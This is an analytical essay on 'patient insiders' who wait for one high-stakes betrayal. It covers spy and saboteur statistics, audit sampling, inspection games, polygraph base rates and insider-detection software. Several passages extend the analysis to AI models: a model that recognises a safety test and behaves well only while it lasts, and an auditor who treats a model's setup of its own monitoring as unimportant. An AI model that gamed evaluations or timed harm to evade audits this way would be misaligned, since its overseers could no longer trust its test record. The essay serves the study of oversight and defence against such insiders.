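Access to the investigation helps a repeat offender far more than it helps someone who plans a single betrayal, because the patient insider has not yet committed an offence for an investigator to find. Hanssen and Williams needed to know whether anyone had noticed their last offence before they committed the next.

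### Planned patience and late changes of loyalty

To show that someone waited, an investigator needs evidence that the person intended the act well before committing it. The emails to Collin provide that evidence, which makes Jia Tan the best example of planned patience among these cases. But Tan may have been waiting to gain trust and finish technical preparations more than for the stakes to rise sharply.

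Three people who spied for Cuba also planned their betrayal long in advance. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student in Washington. She recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes, and in 1985 the two travelled secretly to Cuba for training. Montes then became the top specialist on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Velazquez held a series of government legal jobs. The third, Kendall Myers, was a teacher whose Cuban handlers told him to find work with access to secrets. He moved into a State Department job with a security clearance in 1985.

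All three spied regularly, according to Herbig's accounts. Montes reported to Cuba for 17 years, and Myers and his wife spied for 30. They were patient about getting the right job, but once they had it, they didn't wait for a single major opportunity to betray.

People who plan to betray an employer are not always patient. Edward Buchanan joined the US Air Force to sell its secrets. In 1985, while still in training and before his clearance came through, he offered East Germany and the Soviet Union classified documents that he didn't have. Air Force investigators posed as buyers and caught him.

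Beant Singh, Lu, Bishop and the database administrator look like people whose loyalty changed late. In each case, an event between the good service and the harm could explain the harm: an assault on a holy place, a demotion, a love affair or a rejected complaint. This is weaker evidence than the emails in the xz case, because a person's life nearly always contains some event that seems to explain what came next. But nobody has produced evidence that any of the four meant harm earlier. If their loyalty changed when it seems to have, Singh was a patient insider for a few months at most and Lu for perhaps a year or so.

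Karzai's guard doesn't clearly fit either description. Hasan's views hardened in public, and Hanssen and Williams betrayed their employers repeatedly. So of about ten well-known cases, only one shows deliberate patience lasting years.

### How long known spies lasted

The largest public counts of American spies come from PERSEREC, a US defence research centre founded after the Walker spy ring. Its 2002 study, by Herbig and Wiskoff, covered 150 people and drew on newspapers, books and other open sources. Authorities caught 39 of them, about a quarter, before they had passed on anything. Another 30 spied for less than a year. Only 32, about a fifth, spied for five years or more.

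Many of these people were clumsy. Almost two-thirds had volunteered, most commonly by contacting a foreign embassy, even though the FBI was known to watch the embassies they were likely to contact. Three-quarters of the failed attempts came in the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets for quick money. By contrast, all but one of the people recruited by a foreign intelligence service passed something on. A professional service can teach a recruit when to keep quiet and turn down people who look likely to fail.

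Herbig's 2017 update covers 209 people and groups them by when they began to spy.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for less than one year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| Spied for one to five years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
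| Under 30 when they began | 38% | 56% | 16% |
| Aged 30 to 39 when they began | 38% | 20% | 33% |
| Aged 40 or over when they began | 24% | 24% | 51% |

The share of spies who lasted five years or more has halved, which Herbig calls heartening. Part of this fall is probably not real, because the count ended in 2015. Anyone who began spying after 2010 could not have lasted five years by then, and a successful spy who began in 2000 might still have been undiscovered. Spies who began earlier have had longer to be found. The FBI arrested Kendall Myers only in 2009, and prosecutors kept the charges against Velazquez secret until 2013. Such discoveries add long careers to the earlier groups, and may later add them to the latest group too.

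The change in age is harder to explain away. Half of those who began spying after 1990 were at least 40, and many people of that age have years of honest work behind them. We would expect this if most betrayers turn late, as Bishop did, but also if they had joined with bad intentions and waited 20 years, so age can't tell us which happened. The figures on duration can't either, because they measure how long people spied, not how long they had behaved well before they started.

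Herbig and Wiskoff found that very few people seek access to secrets in order to spy, so they advised the government to spend more of its effort on rechecking experienced staff. That advice makes sense if people usually change after they are hired. But in 2002 Myers was still at the State Department and Velazquez had just resigned from a US embassy, so neither was among the 150 people in the study. Montes was under arrest, but the researchers left her out of their statistics because no court had yet sentenced her. Adding these three would not overturn the finding, but their cases show that planned betrayals can take the longest to be counted.

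The count also depends on which spies a government chooses to expose. From 1954 to 1976, a secret agreement with the Justice Department let the CIA decide whether to refer employees accused of crimes for investigation. Officials often preferred to ease a spy out quietly, because a trial might reveal secrets. The FBI investigated the physicist Theodore Hall in the early 1950s for giving atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, but the public did not learn of his spying until 1996. After the policy changed in the late 1970s and new laws protected secrets during trials, prosecutions rose sharply. Authorities arrested 62 Americans for crimes related to espionage in the 1980s. Much of the increase came from the government's greater willingness to prosecute, so it does not show that disloyalty rose by as much.

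### What colleagues noticed about saboteurs

Sabotage should be closer to the single betrayal than spying is, since a saboteur can do most of the harm in one night. The most widely quoted figures come from the *Insider Threat Study* by the U.S. Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at the Software Engineering Institute. The study's 2005 report examined 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which current or former staff used computers to damage American organisations in sectors such as banking, telecommunications and government. It left out people whose main motive was money.

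Eighty per cent of these saboteurs had worried someone beforehand, for example by arriving late, arguing with colleagues or doing poor work. An event or series of events triggered the attack in 92% of cases. Dismissal was the most common trigger, at 47%, followed by a dispute with an employer at 20% and a demotion or transfer at 13%. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of cases.

Security guides often quote a higher figure, that 97% of saboteurs had attracted attention. That figure comes from a follow-up study, SEI (2008), and represents 29 of only 30 people. The researchers chose cases whose files contained enough information to model how each conflict had developed. This selection probably raised the figure, because a file contains more information when supervisors have complained about someone than when nobody noticed anything. The report warns that its findings cannot be generalised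 to other cases with any confidence.

Its finding that all the saboteurs in the 30 cases had personal predispositions to sabotage rests on about 18 people. These predispositions include mental illness, poor social skills and a history of breaking rules. The 2006 SEI report, which drew on the same project's 30 sabotage cases, had information on predispositions for only 60% of them.

These people mostly do not resemble the patient insider. Fifty-nine per cent had already left the organisation when they attacked, and more than half no longer had authorised access. They were usually retaliating for something that had gone wrong at work. Although 62% had planned the attack, 85% had not considered how severe the consequences might be for themselves. An insider who follows the threshold model would weigh those consequences carefully before acting.

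The study gives employers some hope of catching angry saboteurs. In 37% of cases someone could have noticed the planning, and in 31% another person, usually a colleague, knew something about what the insider intended or was doing. The study is less informative about the fifth of insiders who had drawn no concern, roughly ten people. Any of the 49 who had been quietly waiting for a good opportunity would most likely be among those ten.

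### Reading the signs backwards

Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it does not show that lateness or quarrelling predicts sabotage. To show that, researchers would need to know how often people who never harm their employer behave the same way. If, for example, 40% of the saboteurs' colleagues had also drawn concern, the behaviour would be twice as common among saboteurs. If 75% had, it would be almost useless as a warning sign. The study has no comparison group, so it does not show which is closer to the truth.

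The same problem affects Herbig and Wiskoff's finding that 80% of known American spies had shown a listed security concern. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, cite a study of 24 convicted spies in which 20 had difficulties with alcohol. To judge whether that is unusually high, we would want to know how many loyal officers of the same age, in the same jobs, had similar difficulties when their drinking was investigated as thoroughly.

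After a betrayal, journalists, lawyers and former colleagues go through the culprit's life and find debts, affairs and odd remarks that they would never have looked for in anyone else. This encourages hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. Shaw and Sellers acknowledge this risk, noting that after each major betrayal, investigators with "20/20 hindsight" report that someone missed the warnings. They then propose a path that many insiders seem to follow, from personal weaknesses through stress and troubling behaviour to a poor response by managers.

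Their examples show how hard it is to avoid the problem. They list travel history as a risk factor and mention that Ana Montes spent many summers with her family in Puerto Rico and a year of college in Madrid. Thousands of loyal Americans have done the same. They also write that normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts. This would be hard to disprove, because once someone has shot a colleague or sold a secret, almost any oddity in his past will count as evidence that he was not well adjusted.

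They have better grounds for saying that only a small minority of people with these weaknesses go on to do harm, and only after further stress. They also point out that help from an employer can stop people before they do harm. If so, some troubled people who were heading for sabotage never committed it, and their warning signs looked like false alarms even though they were real.

A method that relies on visible trouble will work worst on people who show none. Hasan, the database administrator and most of the 49 saboteurs gave their employers something to notice. Jia Tan was pleasant, competent and willing to do dull work, and the angry emails were sent under other names, so a list of troubling behaviour would not have identified Tan.

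### The cases nobody can count

These studies cannot show how common patient insiders are, even among people already willing to betray. Imagine an agency with 20 spies who pass documents every month and 20 patient insiders, each waiting for one rare opportunity. After ten years, it might have caught 15 of the monthly spies but only three of the patient insiders, because the other 17 had not yet had their opportunity. A researcher who counted the known cases would find five monthly spies for every patient insider, although the agency had hired equal numbers of each.

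The error could also run the other way, because a reader of famous cases may think spectacular betrayals are more typical than they are. A dramatic betrayal, such as the murder of a prime minister, gets into books on the subject, while an employer may dismiss a petty thief and tell nobody. The Secret Service and CERT researchers took their cases from news reports, court records and Secret Service files, and noted that organisations may be reluctant to report such incidents even to the police.

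Better detective work would find more of the people who have already acted, as it did when Montes told the FBI about Velazquez. It cannot find the insiders who waited and then retired, changed their minds or never got the chance, because they did no harm and nobody had a reason to investigate them.

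## What random audits can and cannot find

An employer that can't tell which of its staff are waiting to betray it can still audit a random share of what they all do. Whether this catches anyone depends mostly on how many bad acts there are to find.

### The chance of catching a bad act

Let f be the audit rate. A single bad act escapes the sample with probability 1 − f. If an insider commits k bad acts and the auditor picks each action independently, all of them escape with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance that the sample includes at least one is therefore

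1 − (1 − f)^k

The auditor must also recognise the act as bad when she looks at it, and a forged invoice may look like any other. If she recognises a bad act with probability d, her chance of catching any particular one is fd, and her chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − fd)^k

The table uses an audit rate of 2%.

| Bad acts | Chance of a catch if she recognises all of them | Chance of a catch if she recognises half |
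|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 20 | 33% | 18% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 228 | 99% | 90% |

If an auditor checks a random 2% of actions, an insider who acts once will escape 98 times in 100, even if the auditor recognises every bad act she checks. Doubling the audit rate doubles her work and raises her chance of catching the act to 4%. To have a 90% chance of sampling a single act, she must check 90% of all actions. If she recognises only half of the bad acts she checks, she will miss a single betrayal half the time even if she checks every action. Low-and-slow harm gives her many more chances to sample a bad step, but her chance of recognising each one may be close to zero, and catching such harm takes tests that add the steps together.

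The IAEA uses the same arithmetic when it samples nuclear material. Geist (2017), in *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory training course, describes a power station with 100 fuel assemblies that hold an average of 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235 each. The agency wants a 50% chance of detecting the diversion of 75 kilograms, which it treats as roughly enough for one bomb. To take that much, a thief would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies. Finding one dummy is enough to expose the theft, so the agency judges its plans by the chance of finding at least one, as Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. Inspectors therefore need to measure only five assemblies, which gives them a 56% chance by exact calculation.

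Five measurements are enough because the thief has to steal from 15 assemblies to get 75 kilograms. If a single assembly held all 75 kilograms, five measurements would have a 5% chance of finding the theft, and the inspectors would need to measure 50 assemblies to reach the agency's target.

These formulas also assume that the bad act is on the list the auditor samples from. Dresher (1962) warned in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, that the inspected side may tamper with whatever the inspector samples. If a storekeeper never records a delivery, an auditor who samples from the records has no chance of selecting it, whatever audit rate she thinks she is using.

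### The rule of three

An auditor who finds nothing may have missed bad acts that are too rare to have turned up in her sample. If a share p of all actions are bad, n independent checks will all come back clean with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the sample would have included at least one bad act more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the upper 95% bound on p. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

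In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, provided the sample was larger than 30. By this rule, after 10,000 clean trials the true rate could still be as high as about 300 bad acts per million trials.

The best estimate of a risk may be far below the upper bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, which radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the first 167 patients to receive the new one had none. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. But doctors had good reason to expect the two agents to be about equally risky. When Winkler and colleagues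 included that expectation, they estimated the next patient's chance of a reaction at 0.022%.

So when a record contains no events, the conclusion depends heavily on what one believed beforehand. Doctors had years of experience with the old contrast agent, but employers have nothing comparable for patient insiders, because no one can tell from the known cases how common such people are.

The same arithmetic applies to safety tests of AI models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving no harmful responses in a test of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public test. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is 95%.

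Both figures treat the prompts as independent, but test prompts often aren't, because their writers produce many variations on a few templates. In one of Kaur's examples, 520 prompts in families of 25 moderately similar ones provide only about as much evidence as 150 independent prompts. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that when tests may be related, a perfect record can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with a few failures. One possible explanation is that a perfect record may come from effectively repeating one test many times, while scattered failures suggest that the tests were different.

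### When the next night is different

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble later use. A patient insider deliberately breaks this assumption by saving the harm for a situation that rarely appears in the record. As Kaur shows, clean results, however many, then place no upper limit on later harm unless someone can justify a link between the tests and later use.

Engineers face a version of this problem, without the deception, when they move a self-driving car to a new city. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose counting only part of the car's earlier failure-free record and combining it with evidence from the new city. This is sensible for a car because, unlike a patient insider, it doesn't deliberately hold off failing until its circumstances change.

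Suppose a guard has worked 2,500 shifts without incident, and the strongroom held valuable metal on 25 of them. If we treat all the shifts alike, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.12% for the chance of a theft on any one shift. But if he would steal only when there is metal to take, only those 25 shifts are relevant, and the bound for each rises to about 11%. Even those shifts are relevant only if the metal was worth enough to tempt him. If he is waiting for a shipment ten times as large as any so far, none of his past shifts show whether he would steal it.

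### How much a clean record proves

An employer usually wants to know about a particular person rather than a rate. Bayes' rule shows how much a clean record should change the employer's view of that person. The odds that someone is disloyal after the employer sees a clean record are the odds before seeing it multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance that a disloyal person would have a clean record, divided by the chance that an honest person would.

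Suppose an insider offends in 1% of the acts that an auditor examines, and the auditor recognises every offence. The insider's chance of passing 500 audits is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, while an honest colleague is certain to pass. If the employer began with odds of 1 to 99 that an employee was this kind of offender, 500 clean audits would reduce them to about 1 to 15,000. If the auditor recognised only half of offences, the odds would still fall a long way, to about 1 to 1,200.

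An insider who never offends at low stakes is as certain to pass all 500 audits as the honest colleague is. The likelihood ratio is 1, so his passing should leave the employer exactly as suspicious of him as before.

If a company of 1,000 people has ten regular offenders of this kind and ten patient insiders, the auditor will probably catch all ten regular offenders and none of the patient insiders by checking 500 acts by each person. The company is better off with half its disloyal staff gone. But if it then fills its most sensitive posts with people who have clean records, about one appointment in 100 will still go to a patient insider, roughly the same rate as if it had chosen at random from the original staff.

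A record is more useful if it includes real temptations. Suppose a patient insider has a one-half chance of stealing on any night when the strongroom is full. If a guard stays honest through three such nights, the odds that he is this sort of insider fall to an eighth of what they were. But an insider may have a higher threshold than the employer imagines. In the threshold model of waiting, someone holding out for the largest payoff refuses the second-largest every time, so the employer would see him resist a great temptation and wrongly take that as evidence of honesty.

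An employer can also stage a temptation, for instance by leaving a false delivery seemingly unguarded. Kaur makes the general case for such targeted tests of AI models. If dangerous models fail a test 90% of the time and safe ones 10%, a single pass cuts the odds that a model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. If the question is instead whether a model does harm once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, an equal change in the odds takes about 4,400 ordinary prompts with no harm. An employee or a model that recognises the test can pass it by behaving well while it lasts.

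### Three nights and one inspection

Once an insider plans around the checks, the inspector has to allow for his plans. Dresher's memorandum began the mathematical study of this contest, now called an inspection game. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, surveys its later uses, including arms control, auditing and the policing of pollution. In these games both sides need to be unpredictable. If the inspector always comes on Monday, the thief will steal on Tuesday, and if he always steals on Tuesday, the inspector will start coming that day.

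Suppose an inspector can visit a store on one night out of three, and a guard wants to steal from it once. The guard can see whether she has already visited. If she visits on the night he steals, she catches him and he loses 1. Otherwise he gains 1. This is a small case of Dresher's game, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves for any number of nights and visits.

If she chooses each night with equal probability, the guard can wait for her visit and steal on a later night, when he knows she has no visits left. Two times in three, she comes on the first or second night and he steals safely. If she comes on neither night, he stays honest on the third and loses nothing. This plan is worth 2/3 to him, compared with 1/3 for stealing on the first night.

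She does better to choose the first night with probability 1/4, the second with 1/4 and the third with 1/2. If the guard steals on the first night, he succeeds three times in four, which is worth 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 to him. Stealing on the second night is worth the same. If he waits for her visit, it comes early enough for him to steal afterwards half the time, so that plan is also worth 1/2.

The guard has to be unpredictable too. In the solution, he steals on the first night with probability 1/4. If neither of them acts that night, he steals on the second with probability 1/3. If neither acts on the second night either, he knows that she must come on the third, so he stays honest.

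Heavier penalties help the inspector. If the guard stood to lose 9 instead of 1, his position would be worth 1/6 instead of 1/2. But no penalty would reduce its value to zero, because there is always a chance that her visit will come early and leave him a free night.

Von Stengel also studies a version in which the inspector commits in advance to publicly announced odds, perhaps by using a roulette wheel that both sides can see. Even a theft she catches counts as a failure for her, because she would rather nobody tried. The guard stays honest while she has visits left and steals once she has none, so a limited supply of inspections can turn an ordinary thief into a patient one. An employer can avoid this by making a new random draw every night, so that a visit on Monday does not make Tuesday any safer for a thief.

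### More checks where more is at stake

In the three-night game, the store is worth the same every night. Where the stakes vary, an auditor can focus her checks on the actions that would be worth most to a thief. If she checks 20 of a clerk's 1,000 monthly payments at random, she has only a 2% chance of checking his one enormous transfer. She is certain to check it if she instead picks the ten largest payments and ten others at random. A check made after the money leaves the bank would reveal the loss but not prevent it.

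This makes her somewhat worse at finding small frauds. If the clerk pads 100 of his ordinary payments, her chance of sampling at least one falls from about 88% to about 66%. Most employers would accept that, because the clerk has to try again next month, which gives her another chance to catch him.

The IAEA also checks more thoroughly when the material is more dangerous. According to Geist, it aims for a 90% chance of detection for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which a bomb-maker could use directly, and 50% for less dangerous uranium. When a few containers hold enough for a bomb, inspectors have to measure most of them to reach the higher target. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough. If a store had 100 cans with 4 kilograms in each, a thief would need only two, and inspectors would have to measure 69 to reach 90%. If each can held 8 kilograms, they would have to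 measure 90.

All this depends on the inspector knowing how much material each item contains. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out that the IAEA's usual formula assumes all items in a group weigh the same, which is rarely quite true. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* considers a thief who exploits the differences to empty as few items as possible. Suppose ten of the 100 fuel assemblies at Geist's power station held 7.5 kilograms each and the rest slightly less than the average. The thief would take those ten instead of 15 ordinary ones, and the inspectors' chance of finding a dummy would fall from 56% to 42%.

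Inspectors can measure weight, but in other work the insider may be the only one who knows which action matters. Before Jia Tan added a backdoor to xz, it would not have ranked high on most lists of dangerous software. An auditor who ranks an AI model's tasks by financial value would put setting up the model's own monitoring software near the bottom, because that task involves no money.

For this reason, an auditor should keep checking some unimportant-looking actions at random. These checks also discourage the insider from moving to whatever the auditor has stopped watching. But they protect only weakly against a single action that the auditor has misjudged as unimportant. In the clerk's case, the auditor now checks about 1% of the ordinary-looking payments, so if the disastrous payment looks ordinary, she is half as likely to find it as when she picked all 20 at random.

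### What the insider has to lose

Audits can also deter people, and a low audit rate may be enough for this. On public transport, a passenger who dodges a €3 fare and risks a €60 fine breaks even on average when inspectors check one trip in 20. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, finds that the best rate of checking is the fare divided by the fine, and that the figures for Munich roughly fit. Some passengers will still cheat, because if nobody did, the company would have no reason to pay inspectors. A transport company can tolerate a few unpaid fares, but the same approach would not be acceptable for a strongroom, where a single theft could be a large loss.

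For more serious offences, suppose the insider gains g if he escapes detection. If he is caught, he loses that gain and a further L. If the chance of detection is c, the betrayal is worth (1 − c)g − cL to him on average, so he does better to stay honest when c is greater than g/(g + L). The table assumes that L is equivalent to £100,000.

| Gain if he escapes | Chance of detection needed to deter him |
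|---|---|
| £1,000 | 1% |
| £10,000 | 9% |
| £100,000 | 50% |
| £1 million | 91% |
| £10 million | 99% |

A 2% audit rate is therefore enough to deter the thousand-pound theft but far too low for the others. In principle, an employer could make up for this with heavier penalties. Von Stengel proves that an inspector can keep to one schedule, without knowing how much the inspectee has already stolen or what the next theft is worth to him, if and only if the penalty rises in proportion to the gain. But real penalties can't keep rising, because an employer can dismiss someone only once and a court can't imprison him for longer than he lives.

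L consists mostly of the insider's future salary, pension, reputation and freedom. For a regular thief, it also includes the thefts he still hopes to commit. L shrinks as retirement approaches and drops suddenly when an employer demotes someone or gives him notice. The same audits may therefore deter one person much more than another in the same job.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. Avenhaus accounts for the harm to honest people of being wrongly accused. If false accusations are common, people gain less by being honest, so the inspector needs a higher chance of detecting cheating to keep them honest.

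An insider who is caught often keeps what he took, or has already got what he wanted, although the discussion so far has assumed that he loses it. Avenhaus considers a site where a thorough inspection at the end of each year is certain to uncover any violation. The longer a violation goes undiscovered, the more the violator gains, but the sanction is the same whenever it is discovered. If the sanction exceeds the gain from a full year, he will follow the rules even if nobody inspects the site during the year. If the sanction is smaller, he may break them even though he knows he will be caught.

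Extra inspections during the year can help against an insider who gains a little each month, like the clerk who pads payments, because they shorten the time in which he profits. An assassin, or a spy who hands over a whole archive, gains everything on the first day, so earlier discovery takes nothing from him. He will hold back only if he fears the punishment more than he wants the result. No audit could have threatened Beant Singh with anything faster or more severe than what the other guards did to him, and he must have known when he fired that armed colleagues were close by.

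## Why screening for rare traitors produces false alarms

An employer can try to identify dangerous people instead of auditing what people do. US security agencies have long used the polygraph for this. The machine records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence by an American scientific committee, explains why such screening works badly when traitors are rare.

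### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The committee imagined testing 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would have a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times in ten. The committee thought real polygraph screening was less accurate.

Screening requires a threshold for how suspicious a result must be before an employee fails. The committee calculated the results for a strict threshold, which catches most spies, and for a lenient one, which lets most loyal employees pass.

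| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the strict threshold, 80% of spies and 16% of loyal employees fail, so a spy is five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee. Before the test, the odds that an employee was a spy were 1 to 999. A failed test multiplies those odds by five, to 5 to 999, or about 1 in 200. With the lenient threshold, a failed test is much stronger evidence, but 19 in 20 of those who fail are loyal, and eight of the ten spies pass.

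The same test would look very good if police used it on suspects, who are more likely to be guilty. If half of the 10,000 were guilty, 83% of those who failed at the strict threshold would be guilty, and 98% at the lenient one. The committee found that the number of false alarms for each spy caught depends far more on the base rate than on the test's accuracy or the choice of threshold.

At the lenient threshold, passing the test lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. Yet the committee met officials in several agencies who seemed to believe that a pass "cleared" someone. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, the FBI tested about 700 of its staff, and fewer than 1% had results that it could not resolve. The committee inferred that most spies would pass such a lenient test. If Hanssen had taken it three times during 15 years of spying, he would probably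 have done considerable damage before anyone caught him. Bunn and Sagan mention that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraph tests.

Strict screening thresholds hurt loyal staff. The CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases that left officers effectively suspended, sometimes for years.

A patient insider has a further advantage, because screening questions are mostly about the past. The committee's example is "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" An insider who is still waiting can truthfully say no, while someone who passes documents to a foreign embassy every month has to lie. Unless a question about his intentions unsettles him, the patient insider is no more likely to fail than a loyal colleague. If all ten spies in the table were still waiting, the strict threshold would catch one or two of them by chance,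 instead of eight.

The committee thought that polygraphs might deter some people and lead others to confess, but it was struck by how little research there was on deterrence. A test could also deter people without being accurate, as long as they believed it worked.

### Two intrusions in 100,000 events

Network monitoring software has to classify far more cases than a polygraph examiner. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office with about two dozen users. Its computers record 100,000 events a day, and two are intrusions.

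Suppose the software catches both. If it also raises an alarm over one harmless event in 100,000, the office gets about one false alarm a day, and two-thirds of its alarms are true. If it raises an alarm over one harmless event in 1,000, the office gets 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are true. Axelsson writes that by then nobody will care when the alarm goes off.

When attacks are very rare, whether an alarm is worth investigating depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, and much less on how many intrusions the software misses. At the lower false-alarm rate, software that caught only 70% of intrusions would still be right in 58% of its alarms, compared with 66% for software that caught them all.

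Axelsson's office has two intrusions every day, but an employer might face only one betrayal in ten years. In that time the office would record 365 million events. Even with the better software, its staff would have to investigate about 3,650 false alarms to find the one betrayal, and most of those alarms would probably come before the betrayal.

### Detectors tested on imaginary employees

Companies seldom share records of what their staff do, so most researchers test insider-detection software on synthetic data from CERT, the centre that helped to produce the *Insider Threat Study*. The data simulate the logins, emails, file use and web browsing of an organisation's staff. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which offers a newer synthetic dataset, calls the CERT data the canonical benchmark. One widely used version covers 1,000 employees over 17 months, according to *User-Based Sequential Modeling with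 Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025). Seventy of the employees are malicious, and together they commit 7,323 malicious acts.

Both numbers make detection easier than it would be in a real organisation. The base rate is 7%, which is 70 times the rate in the polygraph example. If these 1,000 employees took that polygraph test at the strict threshold, about 27% of those who failed would be guilty, instead of 0.5%. The malicious employees also commit more than 100 malicious acts each on average, so a detector that misses one act has many more chances to catch the same person. Good results on such data are therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch an insider who acts once.

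CERT's simulated honest employees are also unrealistic, because its software generates their activity by random sampling, which makes them more predictable than real people. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues warn in *Facade* (2024) that this can make false-alarm rates look lower than they would be in a large company. *Chimera* (2025) also attributes detectors' many false alarms and poor performance after adoption to unrealistic data.

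Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested detectors on a newer simulation, modelled on Google's computer systems, and on 58 days of real logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The real logins included activity by a red team, people playing the part of attackers. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, the best detector found 71% of the simulated attacks, which included attacks by both insiders and outsiders. With the same limit, the detectors found the red team's activity only once.

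The comparison isn't quite fair, because the detectors had much less information in the Los Alamos data, which contain only logins, than in the simulation, which produces 35 kinds of log. But few real organisations keep records as complete as the simulated ones, and Canale treats the good results in the simulation as best cases.

### Planted thieves in a real company

The US defence research agency DARPA paid for a more realistic test. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013) used data on about 5,500 people at an unnamed company, who produced 5.5 million records a day. A separate red team led by CERT added invented misconduct to the records of a few of these people. In the main scenario, three employees conspired by email and instant message to steal the company's intellectual property and start a rival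 firm. The researchers submitted their results before learning what the red team had planted.

The researchers ranked user-days, each covering one person's activity on one day, from most to least suspicious. The table compares two of their detectors. One looked for any unusual combination of behaviour, and the other for a pattern they had drawn up from known cases, in which an ambitious employee recruits others to steal.

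| User-days an analyst reviews | General detector, September (98 planted) | Pattern detector, September (98 planted) | General detector, October (44 planted) | Pattern detector, October (44 planted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Top 500 | 3 | 43 | 5 | 12 |
| Top 5,000 | 72 | 48 | 37 | 15 |

In October the general detector had an accuracy index of 0.979, well above the 0.90 in the polygraph example. Yet an analyst who reviewed its top 500 user-days would have found five planted ones and 495 false alarms. The analyst would have needed to review 5,000 user-days to find 37 of the 44 planted ones. The pattern detector did much better near the top of the list because the red team had planted something close to the pattern it was designed to detect. It might have completely missed an insider with a different plan.

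Ranking people by a whole month of activity was more encouraging. One method placed all six of October's planted insiders among the 228 most suspicious people in the company. That is 37 innocent people for each insider, compared with 200 for each spy in the strict polygraph test, at a similar base rate. But Senator and colleagues ran 484 experiments, and a company could not have known beforehand which method would do best. The planted insiders were also fairly active, with about seven days of suspicious activity each.

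The strongest recent evidence comes from Facade, a detector that Google has used since 2018 and described in a paper at the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium. Facade learns which employees normally use which documents, databases and internal websites. It compares facts about the employee, such as role, team and meetings, with facts about who has used the resource before, and gives a high score when they do not match. Its designers had too few real attacks to train it on, so they trained it on ordinary activity and on artificial mismatches that stood in for attacks.

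Kantchelian and colleagues tested Facade by mixing simulated attacks into real activity at Google. They report that it can identify attackers while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.01% of users a day. In a workforce of 100,000, that is up to ten people a day, the most they wanted analysts to investigate. For a single event, such as opening a sensitive document, the false-alarm rate can be as low as 0.0003%. Google's staff generate tens of billions of events a year, so even this rate would produce at least 80 false alarms a day before further filtering.

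These rates are far lower than the roughly 1% that Kantchelian and colleagues often found in earlier studies. They acknowledge that keeping false alarms so low means missing more attackers, but consider this tradeoff necessary. Within weeks of its introduction, Facade also uncovered several real malicious events that nobody had suspected.

### When the harmful act looks normal

Facade can react to one event, so software can sometimes detect a single betrayal. An engineer may set off an alarm as soon as she opens the plans for a chip that nobody on her team has worked on. If she intends to sell the plans next week, her employer still has time to stop her, but if she has already sent them abroad, the alarm only helps to identify her.

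Facade assumes, however, that a rogue employee will behave in ways that are unusual for someone with the same role and access. A patient insider can wait until his job routinely involves the target. A treasurer authorised to make large transfers can steal by making one more. A detector of unusual behaviour would have found nothing to flag about Indira Gandhi's armed guards until they shot her.

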